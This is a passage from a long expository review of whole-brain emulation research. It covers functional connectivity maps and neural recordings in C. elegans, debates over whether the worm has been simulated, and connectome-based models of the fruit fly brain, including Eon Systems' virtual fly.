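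They pooled data from all the worms, which covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head. They recorded some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times. In 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as "functionally connected" to the first. That figure is a lower bound, because many other pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the separate test for its absence.

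A functional connection in this sense includes signals that other neurons relay. Functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart on the wiring diagram. To predict such indirect effects from anatomy, Randi and colleagues simulated the network with synaptic strengths from the connectome, signs estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the agreement across all pairs was poor. R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, which means the predictions were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair.

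The assumed strengths and signs of the connections might have caused the mismatch, so the team next chose the values that best fitted the measurements, while allowing no connection that was absent from the diagram. The fit improved but remained poor. This second test still relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons respond. Other discrepancies do not depend on a simulation. For example, a large fraction of the neuron pairs with a direct synapse counted as functionally non-connected.

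The measured responses were also better than the wiring diagram at predicting how the worm's neurons behave without stimulation. Randi and colleagues tried three ways of predicting the correlations in this spontaneous activity. Synapse counts alone predicted them poorly, the simulation based on the connectome did somewhat better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best.

Modellers can use the same experiment to test their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core set of neurons for forward and backward movement. The modellers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the responses with Randi's map. Such a comparison can reveal when a model reproduces the correlations in neural activity but is wrong about which neurons influence which.

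The map also has limits. The engineered worms are unhealthy and crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their neurons may also signal differently. Only 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because the experiment could not detect inhibition of a neuron that was already silent. Neurons were also activated one at a time, so the map does not show how a cell combines several inputs.

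### Signals outside the synapse

Part of the mismatch with anatomy comes from neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can diffuse from one neuron to another without a synapse. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and of monoamines such as serotonin. The signals measured in these mutants matched the wiring diagram better than those in normal worms.

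The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. All three carry receptors for peptides that RID produces.

A search for other such cases found 53 pairs that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. Their signals travelled about as fast as those of the other functional connections, some in less than a second, so modellers can't treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence. But the 53 pairs are 4 percent of the 1,310 pairs, and agreement with anatomy was still poor in the mutants. Even if the true number is much higher, as Randi and colleagues expect, missing peptide signals don't explain the whole mismatch.

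To work out which neurons could signal in this way, researchers need to know which peptides activate which receptors. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, made from about 160 genes, and about 150 receptors that might detect them. Isabel Beets and colleagues (2023) tested over 55,000 peptide-receptor pairs outside the animal and found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. According to *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, which uses their results, these 461 pairs involve 55 peptide genes and 56 receptor genes, or about a third of each. Some peptides activated several receptors, and some receptors responded to peptides from several genes.

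*The neuropeptidergic connectome* turns the list of matching peptides and receptors into a second wiring diagram. It links two neurons if one expresses a peptide, the other expresses a matching receptor, and the peptide could travel between them given their positions. Like the first diagram, this one shows only where signals could pass. A receptor that responds to a peptide in a dish may never be exposed to enough of it in the worm, and the links have no measured strength or delay.

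Peptides may matter less for fast signalling in larger brains. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits an animal as small as the worm but may be too slow or too weak over the distances in a mammal's brain, although mammals also have neuropeptides and their receptors.

### Recording worms as they move

The Princeton worms could not crawl, so their recordings show nothing about how neural activity relates to movement. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from more than 60 worms that were free to move. Software located the worm's head in live images and moved the microscope stage to keep it in view. In the first set of recordings, 14 worms explored sparse food for 16 minutes each, and the team recorded an average of 143 head neurons per worm. Zanichelli and colleagues put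 the recording rate at 1.7 times per second and the total recording time at about 1,000 minutes.

Atanas and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity as a function of the worm's recent speed, head bending and feeding. On average, 83 of the 143 neurons were significantly related to at least one of these. Some neurons reflected roughly the last second of movement, and others the last half minute. To check for spurious relations, the team tried to explain one worm's neural activity by another worm's behaviour, and only 2.7 percent of neurons showed a significant relation.

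About 30 percent of the neurons changed their relation to behaviour when the worm's behavioural state changed. The wiring is unlikely to have changed much within a 16-minute recording, so even a model of one worm over that period may need more than a single fixed setting for each neuron. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* addresses this problem with a model in which the interactions between neurons vary over time.

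These recordings do not identify causes. As Atanas and colleagues note, a neuron that is active whenever the worm reverses may be driving the reversal or receiving a signal that it is under way. Randi's team measured causal effects but did not measure behaviour, which Atanas's team did, so the two experiments complement each other. Neither measured how learning changes the connections.

### Differences between worms

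Both teams combined data from many animals, which works only if the animals are alike. Some synaptic connections differ even between worms with identical genes. One estimate is that up to 40 to 50 percent of connections differ between worms of the same age and sex, but this probably overstates how differently the worms work, because it counts weak connections as much as strong ones. For instance, the shortest routes on the wiring diagram from RID to URX, ADL and AWB depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four individual connectomes.

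In most pairs of neurons, stimulating the first produced a response in the second only some of the time, and the size, timing and even sign of that response could vary. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's state and history contribute to this variation, along with differences in wiring and gene expression.

Averaging over such variation can produce a simulated worm that behaves like no real one. In the three-neuron example, the weights +1 and −1 average to 0, and with that weight neuron 3 rises to 1 and stays there, which it does in neither animal. Haspel and colleagues propose instead to measure how each neuron's response varies across worms, build perhaps 1,000 simulated worms by sampling from that variation, and compare them with a group of real ones. They leave open whether the variations are linked. If a worm with one unusually strong connection tends to have another that compensates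 for it, sampling each value independently would again give combinations found in no real worm.

### What calcium imaging misses

A recording at 1.7 images per second cannot follow anything that repeats more than about 0.85 times per second. The calcium signal is also slow, which blurs fast events further. This matters less for the worm's graded signals than for a mammal's spikes, but nobody knows whether millisecond-scale events affect the worm's behaviour.

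Both teams placed the marker in the nucleus, which makes neighbouring cells easier to separate, but they could not see calcium signals confined to a neurite. Some worm neurons handle different signals in different parts of the cell, and a single reading from the nucleus merges or misses them. Calcium imaging also doesn't show which peptides are present.

Other methods measure voltage itself, but on fewer cells or for shorter periods. A patch-clamp electrode is accurate to the millisecond, but it requires cutting open an immobilised worm and records only one or a few cells at a time. Fluorescent voltage markers work in intact worms but give weak signals. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that used these markers to record individual neurons in several hundred worms at 20 to 250 images per second, for 30 to 60 seconds each.

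Recordings of the worm's neural activity are also incomplete. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that no available large-scale data set covered 90 percent of the worm's neurons and that the best recordings reached roughly half. Randi's team recorded activity from 186 of the 188 head neurons, but only by combining data from many worms. Haspel and colleagues argue that all the neurons can be recorded, and researchers have imaged whole worms as a proof of concept. Producing a large set of recordings with every neuron identified would take further work.

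### Proposals to measure every neuron

Haspel and 36 colleagues propose to measure the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell in the worm. This function gives a cell's activity over time from the activity of all the cells that influence it, through synapses or otherwise. They argue that a computer with all these functions and a simulated body could reproduce the worm's behaviour without modelling each ion channel.

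Haspel and colleagues' plan relies on automation. Fluid channels would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope that images all of them about ten times per second. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive activator, so a flash over the whole worm would activate a different small, random set of neurons in each animal. They estimate that about 80 percent of worms would have one to three neurons with the activator, though the binomial distribution gives 72 percent. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, and they consider this clearly enough to cover the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

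At those rates, each neuron would carry the activator in about 333 worms a year, which looks ample for measuring the effect of one neuron on another. But any particular pair of neurons would carry it together in only about two worms a year, and fewer than 2 percent of the possible groups of three would occur in any worm. If neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways, one setup running for a year would miss most of the combinations. More setups would help with pairs, but the number of possible combinations grows with group size far faster than any laboratory could add microscopes.

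Paralysis is another difficulty because many neurons behave differently as a moving worm changes state. Haspel and colleagues intend to test their simulations against recordings of freely moving worms, such as those of Atanas and colleagues. They also suggest quieting the whole nervous system chemically to stop a stimulus from spreading through several neurons, but this would make inhibition harder to detect. The plan covers crawling, feeding, defecation, egg-laying and mating. It leaves out learning, which takes longer than the few-minute recordings they can make in large numbers.

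Two members of the group, Boyden and Körding (2025), proposed a more detailed version in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. They would stimulate a living worm, record its neural activity, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. Existing data on genes, wiring and activity come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. With all three from one worm, researchers could learn how a cell's molecules determine its responses. To test the resulting model, they would remove an ion channel from it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm gene-edited to lack the same channel.

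The mapping step depends on expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve fine detail. One protocol enlarges worms up to 20 times, giving a resolution of about 25 nanometres. But the worm's tough outer layer often keeps out the chemical labels, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the method is still unreliable in worms.

Parts of the programme already exist. Randi's atlas covers two-thirds of the neuron pairs in the head, and the engineered strain and NeuroPAL labels are available. The complete measurement was still a proposal in October 2025, when Boyden and Körding described the worm as the place for a first attempt. A month earlier, Zanichelli and colleagues had noted that the worm had no dedicated focused research organisation, a kind of institute set up for a single large technical project. Haspel and colleagues credit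 OpenWorm with a major step in starting the simulation, but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along".

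## Whether the worm has been successfully simulated

Whether anyone has simulated the worm depends on what counts as a simulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* states that computational modelling "can now simulate entire small nervous systems", which is true if running a model of every neuron on a computer is enough. The 2025 essay in Asterisk applies a higher standard and describes simulating the worm as an open problem. By that standard, a simulated worm on simulated agar should behave like a real worm on real agar, react as a real one would to a poke or a flash of light, and keep doing so without its errors building up.

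### Five tests

People who argue about the worm have applied at least five tests, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Closest attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some worm-like movement | OpenWorm's crawling circuit, *Dynamic Worm*, BAAIWorm | passed |
| Predicting neural activity outside the training data | the networks of Simeon and colleagues | passed for up to about 20 seconds |
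| The full range of behaviour | BAAIWorm, which moves toward food | failed |
| Learning from experience | none | no model attempts it |
| Reproducing one particular worm | none | no model attempts it |

Passing the first test means little, because a very simple network can crawl forward. A reader of *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked in the comments how anyone could check a program claimed to be a perfectly accurate worm. People who know a man could judge whether an emulation of him talks as he does. An observer can check whether a simulated worm wiggles or approaches food, but a model can do both through mechanisms that a real worm doesn't use.

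The networks that pass the second test do not use the connectome, so they are not candidates for emulation. Models based on the connectome are candidates, but they predicted responses to stimulation poorly in the tests by Randi and colleagues.

The third test covers much more than crawling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worms that alternate between roaming and staying in one area, and that follow gradients of temperature and chemicals. When food disappears, a worm first searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. Worms also sleep while moulting and under stress, and males leave food to look for mates. BAAIWorm reproduces one of these behaviours. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told Open Philanthropy in 2019 or 2020 that no model captured even half of the nervous system's biological behaviour. This was an expert's impression, because there is no agreed list of behaviours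 to count.

The leading models also do not meet the survey's definition of a minimal brain emulation. BAAIWorm covers too few neurons, and OpenWorm's default model does not represent the diversity of cell types. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of several animals on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten.

### An experiment with two groups of trained worms

In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), software engineer Jeff Kaufman proposed an experiment that covers the last two tests. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food and then seek out that temperature. Kaufman reasoned that it does this without growing new neurons or connections, so it must be changing the strengths of its existing connections. Every simulation he knew of kept those strengths fixed and so could not learn. None took its strengths from an individual animal either, so none could be called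 an upload of a particular worm.

The experiment would go as follows:

1. Train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way, and a second group to respond to it in the opposite way.
2. Scan worms from both groups and build a model of each worm.
3. Give every model the simulated stimulus.
4. Check whether each model responds as the worm it came from did.
5. Show that the models can also learn in a simulated environment.

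A model of a generic worm fails at step 4 because it responds in only one way, so it can match at most one of the groups. The modellers should not know which group each worm came from, or they could adjust a model until it gave the expected answer. With ten worms, someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The models will also fail if the scan misses whatever the training changed. Kaufman was thinking of connection strengths, but the Asterisk essay adds that learning also changes the neurons themselves, for example their firing thresholds. Another reader of the 2021 post doubted that a single number can describe a synapse even at one moment, because its effect depends on its recent activity and the chemicals around it.

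Passing the test would still leave some doubt. If researchers already knew that a certain kind of training alters one molecule at one synapse, they could sort the worms by measuring that molecule and guess everything else in the model. Testing several unrelated kinds of training would make this shortcut much harder.

Some evidence suggests that a scan of a preserved worm could contain what it had learned. A reply to the 2021 post cites a study by Alcor, an organisation that stores people at very low temperatures after legal death. The researchers trained worms to react to the smell of a chemical, cooled them to a glass-like state, revived them, and found that they still reacted. Neural activity stops at such temperatures, so the memory must have lasted in the worms' physical structure. But a modeller would have to find and interpret the memory, which the experiment did not require because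 the revived worms could use it themselves.

People trying to build an upload have also accepted this experiment. David Dalrymple later described the final goal of Nemaload, his abandoned project at MIT, in nearly the same terms. The goal was to upload worms that had learned different behaviours and show that the simulations reproduced those behaviours.

### The worm in the Lego robot

Kaufman wrote his 2014 post in response to news stories about a Lego robot that Timothy Busbice, an OpenWorm contributor, had programmed with the worm's neural connections. *The Worm in the Machine* (2014), a web notice from 17 November, describes this as uploading the connectome and adds that the robot behaves more or less as a worm would. Kaufman quotes a stronger claim from the news site Science Alert, which introduced the idea of uploading a human mind to live forever and then reported that researchers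 had "managed to do just that" with the roundworm.

*open source: Open worm project* (2017), a repost of press accounts, describes a robot in which a sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose neurons and the simulated motor neurons drove wheels. Press stories at the time reported that the robot stopped when the sonar detected something ahead and moved forward or backward depending on which touch sensor someone pressed.

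The pattern of connections came from the worm, but their strengths apparently did not. Kaufman concluded from Busbice's write-up that every connection was weighted +1 or −1. He could not tell how Busbice had chosen the signs, and guessed that they came from the Hiroshima group's fitted model.

The robot passes at most the first test. A few lines of ordinary code can make a wheeled robot stop at an obstacle, so the robot's behaviour is weak evidence that the worm's wiring produced it. Shuffling the connections to see whether the robot behaved differently would have been a useful control.

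A later project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory improved on this a little. According to another reply to the 2021 post, the team set the strength of each connection in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons. The simulated worm reversed direction when it bumped into a wall. The simulation used integrate-and-fire neurons, which are a poor model of the worm's real ones.

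### Predictions and progress reports

Kaufman had first looked into the worm in 2011, to judge how far off human brain emulation was. He expected to find a successful simulation, since the wiring had been known for 25 years and computers could easily handle 302 neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (2011) lists only three attempts to build a complete simulation: the two plans from the late 1990s and the Hiroshima model. None was complete, and all had filled gaps with guesswork or automated fitting. Kaufman concluded that human brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away.

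Larson and Dalrymple both replied that they were working on the problem. Dalrymple thought the connectome was of little help, and compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. In his Nemaload project, a statistical model would choose each new stimulus based on how living neurons had responded. He expected to finish in two or three years.

When asked for numbers, Dalrymple gave a 76 percent probability that a "complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and 99.8 percent by 1 January 2020. One reader asked to bet against him at the odds implied by the second figure, 499 to 1. Dalrymple divided the remaining 0.2 percent into 0.04 percent for an event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16 percent for the chance that the worm was hard enough to simulate that the work would take eight years. He agreed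 that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he did not change his numbers.

Both dates passed without such a simulation, though nobody had settled how to recognise one. Dalrymple said that writing an objective procedure for judging it would take months, and that his own standard was whether the result felt satisfying to him. The 2011 discussion links to two entries on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts, although *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* states that nobody entered his predictions there. A later reader reports that both entries were eventually marked wrong.

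Larson's public estimates were more cautious. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* quotes a 2015 CNN interview in which he said OpenWorm was 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. He later told Open Philanthropy that models captured less than half of the worm's behaviour, but this was not an estimate of the project's progress, so the two figures do not show a trend.

The 2021 post described OpenWorm and Nemaload as having both failed to simulate anything resembling biological behaviour. This is slightly unfair to OpenWorm, whose 2018 circuit produced crawling waves, but neither project reproduced more demanding behaviour. The author wrote the post partly to ask what had gone wrong. Within a week, people who had worked on the problem, including Dalrymple, replied, and the author added their explanations.

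### Why progress has been slow

The first reason Dalrymple gives for cancelling the project is a lack of money. He received on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page and then on the order of $100,000 from Peter Thiel, but the project needed about $1 million, and Thiel lost interest. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* also quotes him as saying that with $1 million at the start, he would not have had to cancel when he did.

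He also explained why no academic group took the project over. It required advances in at least six specialities at once, from genetic engineering to computer vision. Partial results would have been hard to publish, because an upload works only when every component does, and biologists would learn little from a recording of half the neurons that they could not learn more easily in other ways. Worm research is also far removed from the human diseases that attract most funding. A responsible adviser would have steered an ambitious young researcher toward a different project. By his account, very little work toward uploading a worm took place between 2014 and 2017.

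Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar lack of coordination. No single laboratory has all the necessary expertise, and the existing data are scattered across groups and formats. Larson argued in 2021 for a dedicated institute to bring the specialists together. The survey estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

One reader of the 2021 post argued that a failure by a small, poorly funded group is weak evidence of how hard a problem is, giving the example of landing a rocket on its tail. SpaceX first achieved this in 2015, decades after aircraft could land automatically. Another reader pointed out that the experimental DC-X had done it in 1993, with a budget of $60 million. The correction strengthens the argument, because it suggests that the timing depended on who was willing to fund the work. But rocket engineers already knew the physics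 they needed, while worm modellers did not know which biological details mattered.

Some of the instruments Dalrymple needed were not available in 2012. According to the Asterisk essay, patch clamping could cover only about three cells at once. The calcium markers that became standard appeared between 2013 and 2015, as did light-sheet microscopes fast enough to follow neural activity through a volume of tissue. Software also had to track neurons inside a body that bends and stretches. Dalrymple later admitted he had been overconfident, given the microscopes and machine learning of 2012. In 2021 he still could not find a published experiment that combined imaging of the full nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. Randi and colleagues published one for the worm's head in 2023, about twelve years after Dalrymple predicted he would need two or three years.

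Their results also suggest that the problem is harder than Dalrymple thought. He expected stimulation data and a good statistical model to be enough. Randi's team has now collected a large part of those data for the head, but no one has yet used them to build a simulated worm that passes any of the three hardest tests. Experimenters have also found complications, such as signals outside the synapses, and nobody yet knows how many of these a model must include.

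The lack of tools is the best explanation for the years before about 2015, since even a generously funded project would have had to invent them first. After that, the lack of a coordinated effort is a more convincing explanation. Most of the tools now exist, but the measurement of every neuron's responses that Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 was still only a proposal two years later. Carrying it out would also show how hard the problem is. If models built from those measurements still failed Kaufman's experiment, a lack of data could not be the whole explanation.

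Researchers have also disagreed about whether to build simulations before the data exist. In 2011, Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, passed on advice from the worm anatomist David Hall that no one should spend time on simulation yet, because measurements of neurons and synapses were so limited. Larson disagreed, arguing that a simulation shows which measurements are missing and that without one, laboratories collect data with no common purpose. OpenWorm's later history supports both views. Its list of known approximations identifies what experimenters need to measure, but after more than a decade the project still relied on placeholder values for most of the items on it.

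### What the worm implies for larger brains

Computing power cannot explain the failure. Suppose that each of the 302 neurons needs ten simple artificial units to imitate it, that every unit connects to every other, and that the program updates all the connections 1,000 times per second. The load is

(302 × 10)² × 1,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁹ operations per second

A reply to the 2021 post, which makes a similar estimate of 3 billion, notes that small processor cards already performed 200 to 300 trillion. That is at least 20,000 times the load. More detailed model neurons need more computation, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider ordinary consumer hardware sufficient for the worm. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists memory, communication delays, energy use and incomplete biological data among the barriers to larger simulations. Only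 the incomplete data is a serious obstacle for a network of 302 neurons.

This conclusion applies to the levels of detail that modellers have tried. Fitting a model takes many runs, so faster computers help search for unknown values, but they cannot replace the measurements that would show which fit is right. If a faithful simulation of the worm required modelling the movements of individual molecules, computing power could become a limit even for 302 neurons. In his conversations with Open Philanthropy, Larson argued that whoever proposes a simplification has to show that it works. He doubted that integrate-and-fire neurons would be enough for the worm.

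Nobody has emulated the worm, even though computers have been fast enough to run a simple model of it since about 1986 and have become much faster since. The count of 28 doublings from the worm to the human brain therefore starts from a working simulation that does not yet exist.

How pessimistic this should make anyone about human brains is less clear. Kaufman explained his estimate of hundreds of years with a short calculation. The worm had already taken 25 years and might take ten more. He guessed that it represented a hundredth of the discovery needed for a human, and that success would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold:

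(25 + 10) × 100 / 10 = 350 years

Two of these numbers are guesses, and changing either tenfold changes the answer tenfold. One critic compared the problem to the Human Genome Project, where most of the effort went into developing the right methods and the rest went quickly. The critic also suspected that the main difficulty is understanding individual cells, regardless of how many there are. If so, anyone who emulates the worm would already be close to emulating larger brains. Kaufman answered that methods for the worm would not transfer well to humans, because worms are transparent, are thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and learn relatively little. He called this weak evidence. Another reader thought it would be more worrying if worm emulation had worked for a decade and nobody had managed to emulate a snail.

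The worm may also be an unusually difficult animal to simulate first. Its small graded signals are hard to detect with fluorescent voltage markers, whereas the spikes of a mammal's neurons are large and distinct. It relies heavily on neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes them. Its soft body deforms as it moves, so its neurons shift during recording, while a mouse's brain sits in a rigid skull that an experimenter can hold still. Models built from the fly's connectome have predicted the responses of several circuits, which gives some support to the view that the worm is unusually difficult.

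In most other respects the worm is easier to work with than any larger animal. Biologists have named every one of its neurons, the animals are nearly identical genetically, and they are cheap to keep. In 2011 Larson contrasted the worm with the mammalian retina, which was popular with researchers who preferred to start with a mammal. Scientists still disagreed about the retina's cell types, and producing a mouse with a particular mutation took months. According to the Asterisk essay, the microscopes that can record most of a worm's head reach only about 750 micrometres into tissue, so they cannot cover a mouse's brain or a human's. A human emulation would need the same kinds of measurement that are missing for the worm, and they would be harder to make.

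*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) uses the worm as an example, but its author told a reader not to conclude from the worm that human uploads are far away. He pointed out that Dalrymple knew first-hand how difficult the worm was and was still hopeful about a large project to upload humans. That experience gives Dalrymple's hope some weight, but he had also forecast a 99.8 percent chance that the worm would be simulated by 2020.

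## Models built on the mapped brains of flies, fish and mice

In October 2024 the international FlyWire consortium published a fruit fly connectome, which let modellers repeat what they had tried with the worm on a brain with about 460 times as many neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier model of 20,089 neurons, whose connections had to be predicted from images of the cells' shapes. FlyWire's map comes from electron microscope images, which show the synapses themselves.

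### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a running model with almost no fitting. They took 127,400 neurons from an early release of the FlyWire data and treated them all as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units:

20 ms · dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest)

5 ms · dg/dt = −g

Here v is the voltage, with a resting value of −52 millivolts (mV) and a threshold of −45 mV, and g is the input still acting on the cell, which fades within milliseconds. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. A spike in neuron j reaches neuron i after 1.8 milliseconds and changes g there by

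Δg = s_j · n_ij · 0.275 mV

The connectome gives n_ij, the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues assigned the signs using software predictions, made from the microscope images, of the transmitter at each synapse. If more than half of a neuron's output synapses were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, they made all its outputs inhibitory, and otherwise they made them all excitatory.

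The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it using MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. They chose the value at which firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second made MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. By the equations above, one active synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so the neuron needs about 160 synapses active together to reach its threshold, 7 mV above rest. No neuron in the model fires until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

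The model covers 91 percent of FlyWire's final neuron count, between the 90 and 95 percent thresholds for a minimal brain emulation. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, a weakness it shares with OpenWorm's default model.

### Tests in live flies

Shiu and colleagues studied feeding and antenna cleaning in flies because biologists already knew much of both circuits. For feeding, they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active. They then activated or silenced each of the 200 most active neurons in turn and measured the effect on the motor neuron MN9. They checked the predictions against earlier experiments and by using optogenetics on chosen cell types in live flies and recording whether the proboscis moved.

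| Prediction about feeding | Predictions that held |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten types fires MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Which of 106 cell types extend the proboscis when activated | 101 of 106 |
| Six neurons are needed for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Five other water-responsive neurons are not needed | 4 of 5 |

Across 164 predictions, 91 percent agreed with experiment. The screen of 106 cell types inflates this figure, because only 14 of those types moved the proboscis, and predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model did better than that, identifying 10 of the 14 and wrongly picking only one other. Without the screen, its accuracy is 84 percent.

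Some predictions went against what biologists would have guessed. The model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e, which seemed to attract flies to salt, would suppress feeding, but not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. In the grooming circuit, two groups of antennal sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this, although someone looking only at the synapse counts would probably have expected both groups to do so.

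The wiring clearly contributes to the model's results. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in 1 run out of 100, compared with every run of the intact model. The exact value of the free parameter matters less, since changing it by 30 percent either way left accuracy at 85 to 88 percent. Whether connections are excitatory or inhibitory matters a great deal. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

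The model also got some results wrong. In live flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory cell and so frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. The model cannot reproduce this because its cells are silent to begin with, so there is no inhibition to remove. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. The team disabled a gene in Usnea alone that neurons need to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, so it may well act through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate and rely on it instead for comparisons, such as whether adding a bitter taste lowers the response.

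### Training in place of measurement

Many early neurons in the fly's visual system do not spike, so modelling it needs a different approach. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. These model neurons signal through graded voltages, as most worm neurons do. The researchers assembled the wiring from partial maps and repeated the local pattern across 721 columns of the eye, so the model does not describe any individual fly.

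Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that every synapse between the same two types has the same strength. This left 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million without the connectome. They then trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, as one trains an artificial neural network, without using any recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and studied the ten that performed best.

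The trained networks agreed with 26 published studies on many points. Biologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light turning on or off, and the median of the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also developed motion detectors in T4 and T5, the two families of cells where experimenters had found them. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns also got the on-off preferences right, but they were poor at predicting the direction of motion each cell prefers, which therefore required training as well as wiring.

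The wiring and the task together did not fully determine how each cell type behaved in the model. One T4 subtype responds to upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in some of the 50 trained networks, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The three groups had almost the same average error on the task, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the networks in which the subtype preferred upward motion, two of the cell types that feed into it also had the right properties. A recording from one well-chosen cell can therefore replace several others. But the method requires the modeller to know what a circuit is for, and few parts of a brain have a function as easy to specify as detecting motion.

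### The hardware a fly needs

On a single thread of an ordinary processor, the model of Shiu and colleagues takes about five minutes to simulate one second, which is about 300 times slower than real time. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved the model to 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. These are neuromorphic chips, which keep memory next to many small processors and send messages between them only when a model neuron spikes.

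Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories merged all the synapses between each pair of neurons into one weighted connection, which reduced 50 million synapses to about 15 million connections. At four bytes each, those weights would fill 60 megabytes. The uneven wiring made the model hard to fit on the chip, because each processor has very little memory and one neuron receives 10,356 connections, while most have a modest number. The team also had to round the numbers and cap the largest weights, so they checked the result against the original program by stimulating about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and comparing the resulting spikes. They report that the chips run the model orders of magnitude faster than conventional hardware.

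Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can also simulate an insect-sized nervous system, so at this level of detail computing power is no more of an obstacle for the fly than for the worm.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. An animation of a flickering brain played beside it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons produced the behaviour. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

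Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 modelling study, works at Eon, and his brain model is the core of the system. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events to the brain model, reads the activity of a few descending neurons, and moves the virtual body accordingly. Descending neurons carry commands from the brain toward the body.

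| Part of Eon's fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain wiring | measured (FlyWire) |
| Signs of connections | predicted by software from microscope images |
| Strengths of connections | measured synapse counts times one fitted value |
| Visual system | Lappalainen's network, trained on motion; little effect on behaviour |
| Body and joints | modelled on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Link from virtual events to sensory neurons | chosen by hand |
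| Link from descending neurons to movement | chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | missing |

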